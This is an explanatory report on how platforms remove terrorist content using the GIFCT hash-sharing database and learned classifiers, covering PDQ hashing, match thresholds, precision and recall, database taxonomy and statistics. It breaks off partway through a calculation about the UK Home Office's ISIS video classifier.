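# Hash-Sharing Databases and Learned Classifiers for Removing Extremist Content

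## The problem and the two ways of automating it

Platforms that publish what their users upload, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, forbid terrorist and violent extremist material. This includes recruitment videos, posts that praise an armed group, and footage that attackers film of their own killings. Facebook and YouTube say that their software finds nearly all of what they remove before any user reports it. The software works in two ways. One compares each upload with a database of fingerprints of items that somebody has already judged. The other uses a trained model to estimate how likely each upload is to break the rule. Many companies share their fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation of technology companies.

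### Why platforms automate

In August 2017, users were adding more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*. At that rate, 24,000 people would have to be watching around the clock to see everything once. Facebook at the time had nearly 2 billion monthly users writing in more than 80 languages, according to Bickert and Fishman (2017) in the company's *Hard Questions* blog series. Only a tiny share of all this is extremist, so a reviewer who picked uploads at random would spend almost the whole day on material that isn't.

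Attack footage poses a further problem because it spreads quickly. When a gunman murdered ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut the suspect's live broadcast within two minutes. GIFCT's members still identified about 870 visually distinct images and videos related to the shooting (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*). After the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, Facebook counted at least 1.5 million uploads of the attacker's video in 24 hours, although only a few hundred users had seen the original (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020, *Algorithmic content moderation*).

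Removal speed is only a rough measure of harm, though, because a post can collect most of its views within minutes or sit unseen for months. Bickert and Fishman (2018), in *Hard Questions*, objected for this reason to judging a platform by how fast it removes content. Their argument is sound, although Facebook had an interest in making it. Its median time to act on newly uploaded terrorist content rose from under a minute in the first quarter of 2018 to about 14 hours in the second, while the number of new items it acted on rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million.

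Governments also put pressure on the companies. In December 2015 the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, which brought interior ministers and the police agency Europol together with Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Ask.fm. The European Commission's *EU Internet Forum* (2015) says that the Commission would push for faster detection of terrorist incitement. About six months later the companies signed a code of conduct committing them to take down hateful speech within 24 hours. At the end of 2016 German officials were still calling the platforms "too slow", according to DW's *Facebook, Microsoft to curb extremist content* (2016). In May 2017 the G7 leaders called on the online companies to do more, as *Google steps up efforts to block extremism, following Facebook* (2017) notes. In June Britain and France were considering fines, according to Jowitt's *Google Insists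 AI Better Than Humans For Extremist Content Takedown*.

Since 7 June 2022, a binding EU regulation has required hosting services to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order from a national authority (Wahl, *Rules on Removing Terrorist Content Online Now Applicable*). Gorwa and colleagues, writing about earlier European measures, argue that very short deadlines in effect force platforms to automate. In *Do You See What I See?*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) argue that no law should ever require automated filtering, because lawmakers tend to assume abilities that the tools lack.

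### Matching and classification

The two methods do different jobs, although press releases tend to call both "AI". Matching finds copies of items that have already been judged. The platform computes a *hash*, a short string derived from the file, and looks for the same or a very similar string in a list. Classification estimates whether an item is the kind of thing the platform forbids, even if nobody has seen that item before. For this, the platform uses a *learned classifier*, a model that people have trained or instructed to score how likely an item is to belong to a category.

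When someone uploads an exact copy of an Islamic State (ISIS) recruitment video that the platform removed last month, the platform computes the file's hash, finds the same hash in its list, and can block the upload before anyone watches it. Nobody needs to review the video again, because the match lets the platform reuse the earlier reviewer's decision. A classifier would probably give the video a high score, but it makes a fresh estimate each time, and the score may fall just below the level at which the platform acts.

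The second upload is a video that the same group finished this morning. Its hash is not in the list, so matching lets it through, however blatant it is. A classifier trained on the group's earlier videos may give the new one a high score if it shares enough with them, such as a flag, a style of caption or a recurring phrase. But it may also give a high score to a television report that shows the same flag. When Google announced its first extremism classifiers, its *Four steps we're taking today to fight terrorism online* noted that footage of an attack may be news when the BBC broadcasts it and glorification when another user uploads it. Matching has the same difficulty, since a match establishes only that the footage is the same, not why somebody posted it.

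The two methods also use human judgement at different stages. Matching needs a person to approve each item on the list. Classification needs people to label many examples, from which the training process extracts a general pattern, and the model then flags items that no person has approved individually. Labelling takes a lot of work. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, wrote in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* that the company's staff had reviewed nearly 2 million videos by hand for violent extremism between June and December 2017, partly to train its models.

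The two questions do not separate the methods cleanly. Platforms mostly use *perceptual hashes*, which are similar for images that look alike, so a match can cover a resized or lightly edited copy as well as an exact one. Gorwa and colleagues give the example of photographs taken milliseconds apart, which are different images but which a matching system ought to treat as the same. Face recognition combines the two methods, since it generalises from many faces and then matches particular ones. Still, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), perceptual hashing finds only files that differ at most slightly from a known one, while a trained model can pick out completely new images of the type it was trained on. The paper adds that both methods sometimes flag innocent files.

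Once an upload has a match or a score, the platform chooses whether to block it, delete it later, make it less visible, or queue it for a human reviewer. Companies have changed which of these they do.

### From child abuse images to terrorist propaganda

Matching came first, and it was developed to find images of child abuse. On 15 December 2009 Microsoft donated a program named PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects reports of such images. Microsoft's researchers had created the program, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, had developed it further. Many websites automatically resize pictures when they are posted, which defeated earlier kinds of hashing. According to Microsoft (2009), PhotoDNA could still recognise a known picture after such changes. *Facebook and Microsoft battle child porn*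 (2011) reports that Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in May 2011 to search for pictures in NCMEC's database.

On 5 December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos. *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) confirms the date. Three days later, internet companies presented an industry initiative against terrorist content at the second high-level meeting of the EU Internet Forum, according to the European Commission's *EU Internet Forum* (2016). The technique carried over easily from child abuse images, but the arrangements around it did not, because those images are illegal to possess in many countries and bodies such as NCMEC have legal protection to keep and curate them. The four companies curated terrorist propaganda themselves. Each would choose which hashes to contribute,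 starting with the "most extreme and egregious" items it had removed, and would apply its own definition of terrorism to any match. Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online* also contains a promise that no company would remove matching content automatically.

That promise is hard to reconcile with Facebook's statements after Christchurch. Gorwa and colleagues point out that these showed the company had automatically blocked hundreds of thousands of uploads using the shared database. They suggest that companies may act automatically on some hashes and review others, but could not establish how any company decided which to review.

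The same four companies founded GIFCT in the summer of 2017. In their announcement on YouTube's blog, they said the forum grew out of the EU Internet Forum, talks with the British government, and recent G7 and European Council meetings. They planned to work on both methods by refining the hash database and exchanging practices on machine-learning classification. GIFCT was at first a project of its founders. In September 2019, six months after the Christchurch attacks, they announced at an event beside the UN General Assembly that it would become an independent non-profit with its own staff, according to GIFCT's *About*. Nicholas Rasmussen, a former director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, became its first full-time executive director in June 2020. At the same time, GIFCT named a 21-member advisory committee of officials, academics and civil society groups (GIFCT 2020).

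GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, up from four in 2017, and its database held about 2.4 million hashes, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven companies joined during 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic. X (formerly Twitter), one of the four founders, left that year to focus on its internal safety work.

Facebook and Google first publicly described their classifiers for extremism in June 2017. Facebook was then experimenting with a text model built from posts it had removed for praising or supporting groups such as ISIS and al-Qaeda. Reuters' *Facebook Using Artificial Intelligence to Combat Terrorism Content Problem* (2017) described the company's disclosures as a response to political pressure in Europe. Google announced its "content classifiers" within days, and said video analysis models had helped find more than half of the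 terrorism-related content it had removed in the previous six months. By December, according to Wojcicki, machine learning flagged 98% of the videos YouTube removed for violent extremism.

Facebook described a more developed system in November 2018. A model scored posts for signs of support for ISIS or al-Qaeda, and reviewers checked the highest-scoring posts first. Facebook removed a post without review if its score was high enough that the company expected the model to be more accurate than its reviewers. Bickert and Fishman credit reviewing posts in this order with helping to cut the time that user-reported terrorist content stayed up from 43 hours in the first quarter of 2018 to 18 hours in the third.

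### Counting errors

A few standard terms help in interpreting percentages like YouTube's 98%, which are easy to misread. A *false positive* is an item that the system flags even though it does not break the rule, and a *false negative* is a rule-breaking item that the system misses. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. The *base rate* is the share of all items, before any screening, that break the rule.

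Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform receives a million uploads, of which 1,000 are terrorist propaganda (a base rate of 0.1%). Its classifier catches 90% of the propaganda and wrongly flags 1% of the other uploads.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 989,010 | 989,110 |
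| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve flagged items are innocent. Precision is low even though the classifier is not especially bad, because innocent uploads outnumber propaganda 999 to 1, and a small error rate across that many uploads produces more false flags than correct ones.

The platform can require a higher score before it flags an upload. If the stricter setting wrongly flags only one innocent upload in ten thousand but catches 600 of the 1,000 forbidden ones, precision rises to about 86% and recall drops to 60%. The better setting depends on what happens to flagged uploads. Many false positives are acceptable if reviewers check the flags, though this takes staff time, but not if the platform deletes flagged uploads automatically.

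Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not reveal any of this. The classifier in the table is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. This is why Shenkman and colleagues regard claims of "99.9% accuracy" as practically meaningless and prefer precision and recall.

The companies' own figures measure neither precision nor recall. In November 2017 Facebook reported that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content it removed, it had detected 99% before any user flagged it (Bickert and Fishman, 2017, *Hard Questions*). This figure measures only who found the removed items first, so a platform that missed half of all propaganda and wrongly deleted thousands of news reports could also report 99%.

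A matching system's recall depends on which uploads are counted. A good system may find nearly all copies of listed items, but it misses every new forbidden upload, so its recall across all forbidden uploads falls as the share of new material rises.

### Using both together

Most large platforms use both methods. For terrorism, Gorwa and colleagues' inventory lists the shared hash database and learned classifiers at both Facebook and YouTube. The classifiers look for material that the hash check did not match. Once a classifier has flagged a new video and a reviewer has confirmed the violation, the platform can hash the video and catch later copies by matching. Facebook said in 2017 that once it knew of an item, it removed 83% of later copies within an hour of upload.

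Shenkman and colleagues consider matching well suited to known files that circulate repeatedly, and predictive models well suited to categories with plentiful training examples and fairly objective visible features. Extremist propaganda only partly fits the second description. Bickert and Fishman reported that a system built to find one group's content may fail on another's because the language and style differ, so Facebook focused its newest techniques on ISIS and al-Qaeda. A first video from a small regional group is hard for both methods because no hash of it exists yet and there may be few earlier examples to train a model on.

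## How hash matching works and what the GIFCT database holds

Besides perceptual hashes, GIFCT's database holds *cryptographic hashes*. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

MD5, a common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into 128 bits, usually written as 32 characters. The MD5 hash of "hello" begins 5d41402a and that of "Hello" begins 8b1a9953, although capitalising the letter changes only one bit of the stored text. When a messaging app recompresses a propaganda poster, the new file looks identical but has an unrelated hash, so it won't match the original's entry in a list of MD5 hashes.

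Two files with the same MD5 hash are almost certainly identical. In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, describes cryptographic hashes such as MD5 as having very high precision and low recall. He adds that they are small to store and fast to compute and compare. Perceptual hashes need more computing and storage, and they give up some precision for higher recall.

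A perceptual hash is computed from how a picture looks, not from the bytes of its file, but it does not record what the picture shows. According to *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview by the British communications regulator Ofcom, pictures of different things can match if they look very similar, and pictures of the same thing do not match if they look very different. Two photographs of one fighter taken from opposite sides, for example, would get unrelated hashes.

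### One image through PDQ

In August 2019 Facebook published the code for its image-hashing algorithm, PDQ, and for a video algorithm, TMK+PDQF. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company already used both on the terrorist propaganda it removed and shared the hashes with other companies through GIFCT. In 2021 PDQ was the main algorithm in the GIFCT database, which also accepted hashes from Microsoft's PhotoDNA (GIFCT, 2021).

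pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for a version of PDQ in the Go programming language, sets out five steps:

1. The program shrinks the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels, because the later steps would be slow on a full-size photograph.
2. It converts the colours to shades of grey.
3. It blurs the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform. This describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, some changing slowly across the picture and others quickly, and gives each pattern a number (a coefficient) for how strongly it is present. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 coefficients, which belong to slow patterns.
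5. It finds the median of these 256 coefficients and writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The slow patterns capture the broad layout of a picture, such as a dark figure to the left of a bright sky. Recompressing or resizing a picture mostly disturbs fine detail, which PDQ has discarded by the fourth step. Comparing the coefficients with the median makes the hash more stable still. If an edit raises the contrast and doubles every coefficient, the median doubles too, so every bit stays the same.

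The resulting 256 bits fit into 64 characters, each standing for four bits. An example hash in pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), the documentation for another Go version, begins e77b19ca, where "e" stands for 1110 and "7" for 0111.

PDQ also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much the brightness varies across the 64 by 64 grid. A nearly black video frame scores close to zero. Its coefficients are all tiny, so which ones exceed the median depends on noise. Meta's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends discarding any hash with a quality of 49 or less.

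To compare two images, the platform counts the positions where their hashes differ (the *Hamming distance*). Meta's recommended *match threshold*, the largest distance that still counts as a match, is 31. In the passage of its longer technical paper quoted on pkg.go.dev, however, Meta leaves the choice to the system's designer and reports good results with "30, 20, or less".

In practice, thresholds of 30 and 31 produce nearly the same matches. The median divides the 256 coefficients into equal halves, so a normal PDQ hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros. Two hashes with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of positions, so a distance of 31 rarely occurs.

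### Choosing the threshold

For a smaller example, suppose the program keeps eight coefficients, and that for a listed propaganda image they are 12, −3, 7, 0, −9, 5, 1 and −6. The median is 0.5, so the hash is 10100110. Someone then recompresses the image, and the coefficients shift to 11, −3, 8, 1, −9, 5, 0 and −6. The median is still 0.5, but the hash is now 10110100. The two hashes differ in the fourth and seventh positions, a distance of 2. Those bits flipped because their coefficients were close enough to the median for a small shift to move them across it. The first and third coefficients shifted by the same amount but stayed above the median.

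Now suppose that three uploads arrive, and that two of them are copies of the listed image.

| Image | Hash | Distance from the listed image |
|---|---|---:|
| Listed propaganda image | 10100110 | |
| Recompressed copy | 10110100 | 2 |
| Copy with a large logo added | 01010110 | 4 |
| Unrelated holiday photograph | 10101001 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0, the platform flags nothing. With a threshold of 2, it flags only the recompressed copy, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. With a threshold of 4, it also flags the copy with the logo, which raises recall to 100%, and the holiday photograph, which lowers precision to 67%. No threshold can separate the copy with the logo from the holiday photograph, because they are equally far from the listed image.

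Eight bits are far too few for real use. Of the 70 eight-bit strings with four ones, 53 lie within a distance of 4 of any given one, so about three quarters of unrelated images would match. With 256 bits, unrelated images differ in 128 positions on average. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, nearly all unrelated pairs would differ in 100 to 156 positions, and a threshold of 31 would practically never produce a false match.

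The coin-toss calculation makes false matches look rarer than they are, because the hashes of real pictures are less random than coin tosses. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, hashed several large image collections and found that some bits were more often 1 than 0, or the reverse, particularly within a single kind of material. They expected some of this, since pictures of one genre share a layout. Passport photographs, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a flat background.

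The same researchers, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, also tested how far ordinary edits move a hash. They took 225,887 images that police had reviewed and classed as child abuse material in ten investigations, edited each one in several ways, and measured the distance between the original and the edited version. Using a threshold of 30, they found that:

- Converting the file to a random choice of common formats left 99.96% of images within the threshold. In almost 95% of cases the hash did not change at all.
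- Adding a word in one corner usually moved the hash by less than 10.
- Adding an opaque police logo, a quarter as large as the image's shorter side, put just over half of the images beyond the threshold. Dalins and colleagues call this an extreme case.
- Cropping away even less than 5% of the picture took the hash past the threshold. At about 20%, the distance was close to that between unrelated images.

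Cropping shifts everything in the frame, so the wave patterns no longer line up. PDQ can partly compensate by producing extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of the image. When Dalins and colleagues used these, the closest hash still differed from the cropped copy's hash by about 57 bits on average. A platform would have to raise its threshold to nearly 60 to benefit, and they warn that this would slow down searches and produce many more false positives.

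PDQ also takes longer to compute than MD5. On the laptop Dalins and colleagues used, 90% of the MD5 hashes took less than 0.02 seconds each, while PDQ took up to about 0.08 seconds for most images. They thought this very reasonable, since PDQ has to decode the picture first.

### Video, documents and links

TMK+PDQF condenses a video into one hash of fixed size. It first converts the video to 15 frames per second, so a ten-minute video becomes 9,000 frames. It then runs a version of PDQ on each frame but leaves out the last step, so that each frame yields 256 numbers instead of 256 bits. The first part of the hash is the plain average of each of these numbers across all frames. The second part consists of many weighted averages, whose weights rise and fall over time like waves, to preserve information about the order of events.

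The two parts make the search faster. The platform compares the first part first because it takes up only one kilobyte, which is enough to tell most videos apart. This gives a score between −1 and 1, where a higher score means a closer match. If the score reaches 0.7, the platform compares the second part, which takes up 256 kilobytes, and again requires at least 0.7. In tests by Dalins and colleagues, the method worked well with lower bitrates, smaller frames and new file formats, but less well with cropping and watermarks. Adding a five-second title screen to the start of an otherwise unchanged video also cut its performance sharply.

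Meta released a simpler method, vPDQ, in 2022. It hashes individual frames with PDQ and, according to Meta, matches two videos if they share enough similar frames. This should suit excerpts, because a 30-second clip shares its frames with the full video, however long that video is. But the hash grows with the length of the video, which makes a large collection harder to search. Facebook's *Goals and non-goals*, a design document for the company's free matching software, leaves out a full version of vPDQ for this reason. The software is meant to handle images with PDQ and videos with MD5. A small platform that installs it unchanged can therefore find edited copies of an image but only exact copies of a video.

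Matching images takes little computing power. The same design document sets a target of at least 10 million PDQ hashes on one machine, with less than 8 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. That is about four times as many hashes as GIFCT's database contains. One TMK+PDQF video hash takes up as much space as roughly 8,000 PDQ hashes.

None of these methods can recognise an attack during its first live broadcast, because a hash is computed from finished content, as GIFCT acknowledged in 2021, and a live stream is still changing. Hashing becomes useful once people start to upload copies.

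GIFCT extracts the text from a PDF and applies an algorithm called TLSH, which gives similar texts similar hashes, so a manifesto with a new title page or a few altered sentences can still match. GIFCT can also store hashes of web addresses that lead to terrorist material, which lets members check links without GIFCT holding a list of addresses that might contain personal information. Audio was still a gap in 2023, according to Thorley, although ISIS and other groups have long published speeches and songs. GIFCT planned to have a group of members work on audio and on sharing web addresses during 2026.

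### From one member to another

Suppose a video-hosting company finds an ISIS execution video on its service. It removes the video under its own rules and computes one or more hashes of it. If the video meets GIFCT's *taxonomy*, the criteria for what may enter the database, the company adds the hashes with labels. According to GIFCT, the labels describe the type of content, any associated terrorist group, and the behaviour involved, such as recruitment. The company does not share the video or any data about its uploader.

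Some weeks later, someone uploads a recompressed copy to a file-sharing service that is also a GIFCT member. The service hashes the upload, checks the hash against the database and finds a match. In the process GIFCT describes, the service then sends the upload to a human reviewer. The reviewer checks that the match is correct and decides what to do under the service's own policies, which may differ from those of the company that added the hash. The upload might be a supporter's copy or part of a journalist's archive. The reviewer can also tell other members whether the labels seem right.

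A match is meant to inform each member's own decision about what to do with the content, and adding a hash to the database does not remove anything from another member's platform. But GIFCT does not require members to review matches, so a company can set its software to block every match, as Facebook evidently did for copies of the Christchurch video.

Because members share hashes instead of files, they do not have to send each other execution videos, and a stolen copy of the database would be of little use as propaganda. GIFCT states publicly that nobody can reconstruct the original from its hash. Thorley was more cautious, writing that hashes "cannot be easily reverse-engineered" and that there were signs AI systems could partly undo this protection for some algorithms.

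### Which companies use it

Joining GIFCT does not automatically connect a company to the database. A member must first sign an information-sharing agreement, and its use of the database must follow a code of conduct. At the end of 2025, GIFCT listed 23 companies and services that had connected or were in the process of doing so:

- social networks and community apps, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Discord and Yubo
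- video services, including YouTube, Dailymotion, Vimeo and Twitch
- file and text hosts, namely Dropbox, MEGA and JustPaste.it
- more specialised services, such as the link shortener Bitly, the email marketing company Mailchimp, the game developer Niantic, the membership platform Patreon and the video-calling service Zoom.

GIFCT notes that these members focus mainly on what users upload, which is what the database is best suited to screening. It does little for a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, because the company cannot see the pictures its users send and so cannot check them against the database. GIFCT also has members that provide hosting or cloud infrastructure and have no public feed to screen. None of the seven companies that joined in 2025 was on the list at the end of that year, even though two of them, TikTok and Snap, host huge numbers of user videos. Total membership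 had risen to 44 by November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026).

### What may enter the database

Governments have no common definition of terrorism, and neither did the founding companies, so the companies began with a narrow rule. A member could add an image or video only if it had removed the item as terrorist content and a group on the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List had produced it. In practice, nearly all the hashes came from material related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, ISIS and other UN-listed groups.

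The Christchurch attacker in March 2019 belonged to no listed group, so his video did not qualify for the database. GIFCT made an exception for it and the following month turned the exception into a standing procedure, the Content Incident Protocol. The protocol applied when an attacker had recorded or live-streamed a murder or attempted murder during a real attack, and the footage was spreading on members' platforms or seemed certain to. Members could then share hashes of what the attacker or an accomplice had produced. The protocol is now part of the *Incident Response Framework*, GIFCT's wider procedure for alerting members after an attack with an online element. By the end of 2025, GIFCT had activated the framework 35 times and allowed hash sharing in 13 of those cases. It allowed hash sharing again for attacks in Zagreb and in Banga, Philippines, in September 2026 (GIFCT's *News & Updates*).

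Attackers' manifestos took longer to add. As late as July 2021, members could share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the PDF that the attacker had published, even though the man who killed 23 people in El Paso a few months after Christchurch had cited it as an inspiration. GIFCT explained that the manifesto writers were not on the UN list and that the database could only hold hashes of images and videos. A human rights assessment commissioned by GIFCT reported a widespread view that the database's narrow scope reflected a wider bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist groups and too little to white supremacists.

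GIFCT interviewed all its members in February 2021 about how to broaden the rule. One option was to add more lists of banned groups. Lists make it clear whom the rule covers, but they are political. Members pointed out that some governments list activists, journalists and opposition parties as terrorists, and worried about pressure to adopt such lists. It is also hard to tell whether a user belongs to a listed group unless the account makes it obvious.

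The other option was to define forbidden behaviour, regardless of who engages in it. This can cover new movements that no government has listed yet, but the boundaries are hard to draw. Even for bomb-making instructions, members noted that similar material is legal and common in forums about hunting, military training and fireworks. GIFCT concluded that any new category should be specific to terrorism and violent extremism, and decided to add manifestos, publications carrying a group's branding, and web addresses.

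The manifestos entered the database in 2022. In December that year GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) set out three ways for an item to qualify. A group on the UN list may have produced it, or an attacker may have produced it in an incident for which GIFCT had allowed hash sharing. The third way is new and requires the item to pass all four of these tests:

1. The organisation that produced it is not a government body, such as a national army.
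2. It carries a recognisable sign of an extremist group or ideology, such as a logo, slogan or code.
3. The group or movement has hatred of people at its core, based on a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation.
4. The item itself calls for violence in support of that ideology.

The third test narrows this route considerably. An armed anti-government group that targets officials but has nothing against any protected group would fail it, even if the group openly called for killing. The second test excludes unbranded material. The tests do admit neo-Nazi magazines that the UN list never covered, and GIFCT worked with outside experts to choose which manifestos and publications to include. For web addresses, it relies on Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms keep terrorist material off their services and reports links to the companies that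 host it. The criteria have continued to change, and in February 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that it would carry out a working group's recommendations for them that year.

GIFCT now describes the taxonomy as having moved from lists to behaviour. The rule did change in this way, but the labels are weaker evidence of the change than they appear, because members already labelled material from UN-listed groups by behaviour under the original rule. The categories were threats, graphic violence, glorification and recruitment. About 93% of hashes had a label from one of those categories in 2021, and about 92% had a behavioural label at the end of 2025. The percentage does not measure how much of the database now comes from groups outside the UN list.

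### What the numbers mean

The 2.4 million hashes in the database at the end of 2025 represented about 408,000 distinct items. These were roughly 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Glorification was by far the most common behavioural label.

| Behavioural label | Share of behavioural labels, end of 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence | 16.0% |
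| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Imminent credible threats | 2.1% |

GIFCT defined glorification in 2021 as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". The person adding the hash has to use more judgement to apply this label than one such as filmed murder. Three quarters of the labels therefore depend on a fairly subjective decision. A reviewer at another company may see only the match and the label, without the post in which the item first appeared.

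About 13% of all hashes carried a label for a particular attack. Some hashes evidently have both kinds of label, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. Four attacks account for 95% of the incident labels:

| Attack | Hashes with its label |
|---|---:|
| Udaipur, India (2022) | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand (2019) | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, United States (2022) | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany (2019) | 32,258 |
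| Nine other attacks together | 14,045 |

The smallest count is 3 hashes, for a 2023 shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky. An attack in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December 2025 had 6,652 hashes by the end of that month. The counts probably reflect how widely the footage spread, how many versions users made, and how much effort members put into hashing them. They have little to do with how many people died.

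The database's 2.4 million hashes represent far fewer pieces of propaganda, with an average of about six hashes for each distinct item. Members use different algorithms, so one poster may have an MD5 hash, a PDQ hash and a PhotoDNA hash. Every recompressed copy needs its own MD5 hash, and a heavily edited copy may need its own PDQ hash too. After the Buffalo shooting, members identified about 870 distinct images and videos, but the database now has more than 46,000 hashes with the Buffalo label. Some of the difference may come from items that members added later, but much of it must come from repeated hashing of the same footage.

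Tech Against Terrorism has similarly produced several hashes for each file, with 213,512 hashes from an archive of 53,990 verified files, or about four per file. GIFCT's database holds about eleven times as many hashes. It has about seven and a half times as many distinct items as the archive has files, although the two organisations may not count items in the same way.

Extra hashes help a platform recognise more altered versions of items already on the list, but they do not add new items to it. Tech Against Terrorism considers terrorism databases small compared with those for child abuse images, which often hold millions of hashes. It explains that terrorist groups release material irregularly and through channels they control, that whether an item breaks a rule often depends on context, and that work against child abuse images has had decades of legal and financial support.

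The number of distinct items is a better guide to how much the database covers, and it has grown slowly. In March 2023 Thorley counted about 280,000 images, 90,000 videos and 200 texts. By the end of 2025 the database held 49,000 more images, 11,000 fewer videos and still about 200 texts. The number of items can fall because members can withdraw hashes, for instance when they no longer keep the original file.

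## How learned classifiers detect extremist content

GIFCT's database covers about 408,000 items. To find other extremist content, including any new video a group releases, a platform depends on user reports or a learned classifier. To build a classifier, people label training examples according to a written rule, such as a ban on praising terrorist groups. The trained classifier scores each item, and the platform sets thresholds above which an item is sent to a reviewer or removed.

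### Labels, features and scores

The written rule can be long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) puts Bluesky's moderation policy at about 3,000 words and Meta's at about 26,000. People who apply such a rule often disagree. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert judged whether 120 comments were anti-immigrant, after several annotators had labelled the same comments. The expert agreed with 96% of the unanimous labels, but with only 72% of the majority labels where the annotators had split, which happened on about a third of the comments. A classifier trained on labels like these also learns from the doubtful ones.

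The model works with numbers, so software first turns each item into measurable properties called *features*. These may be words and phrases in a text, or shapes such as a logo in an image. A video supplies features from both its frames and its soundtrack. Software often transcribes speech and then analyses the transcript, as Shenkman and colleagues note, so the tune of a chant can get lost. Features can also come from account behaviour. According to Bickert and Fishman, Facebook was checking in 2017 whether an account was friends with many accounts that had been disabled for terrorism.

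A small invented classifier shows the arithmetic. It has four yes-or-no features, each with a weight:

- +3 if the picture contains the group's flag
- +2.5 if the caption contains its slogan
- +2 if the account has ties to several accounts that the platform removed for terrorism
- −2 if the post links to a news site.

The classifier adds up the weights that apply and subtracts 5. It converts the result, t, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). The platform deletes posts that score 0.9 or more and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a reviewer.

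| Post | Features present | Total | Score | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A supporter shares a propaganda poster | flag, slogan, account ties | 2.5 | 0.92 | deleted |
| A former member mocks the poster | flag, slogan | 0.5 | 0.62 | reviewed |
| A newspaper reports on the poster | flag, slogan, news link | −1.5 | 0.18 | stays up |
| A supporter praises an attack in new words | account ties | −3 | 0.05 | stays up |

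Training starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly scores the labelled examples and adjusts the weights to bring each score closer to its label. If most of the examples with the flag broke the rule, the flag ends up with a large positive weight. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which form their own features during training and may contain billions of weights, so the reason for a score is harder to see than in the table.

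The invented rule forbids praise, but the four features are only proxies for it, properties that tended to accompany praise in the labelled examples. The last post in the table is the second-clearest violation of the four, yet it gets the lowest score because it contains neither the flag nor the slogan. The mocking post scores much higher. This problem is realistic, since Bickert and Fishman acknowledged that some of the most effective criticism of ISIS reuses the group's own propaganda. A classifier of this kind "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, and can only infer the policy from what the labelled examples have in common.

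A classifier trained on biased examples learns biased proxies. Shenkman and colleagues warn that news coverage of "terrorist propaganda" often carries racial and religious prejudices, which can affect what a model treats as a terrorist image. If nearly all the violating examples are in Arabic and nearly all the innocent ones are in English, the model may learn to treat Arabic itself as a sign of a violation.

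*SoK*, a review of content moderation research (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), suggests that a platform may want to respond less severely to a classifier's score than to a match, because the score may give less certainty. According to Bickert and Fishman, Facebook took a partly similar approach in 2018, when it held back its model's automatic removals until users could appeal against removals for terrorism.

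### The Home Office tool and the base rate

On 13 February 2018 the UK Home Office announced a classifier for ISIS videos that it had developed with ASI Data Science, a London company. The Home Office had paid £600,000 for the software, and the Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, said she might make its use compulsory by law (Flood, 2018). The developers trained the model on the pictures and sound of more than 1,000 ISIS videos.

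The tool was mainly for small platforms that could not afford to build their own. ISIS supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, according to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*. A third of all links to the group's propaganda spread within an hour of its release, so the Home Office wanted platforms to run the tool during upload, before a video became public.

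The government said that the tool detected 94% of ISIS propaganda with 99.995% accuracy, and that only 50 out of a million randomly selected videos would need human review. The first figure is recall. The other two fit together if 50 per million (0.005%) is the rate of false alarms. Precision then depends on how common ISIS videos are among the uploads:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

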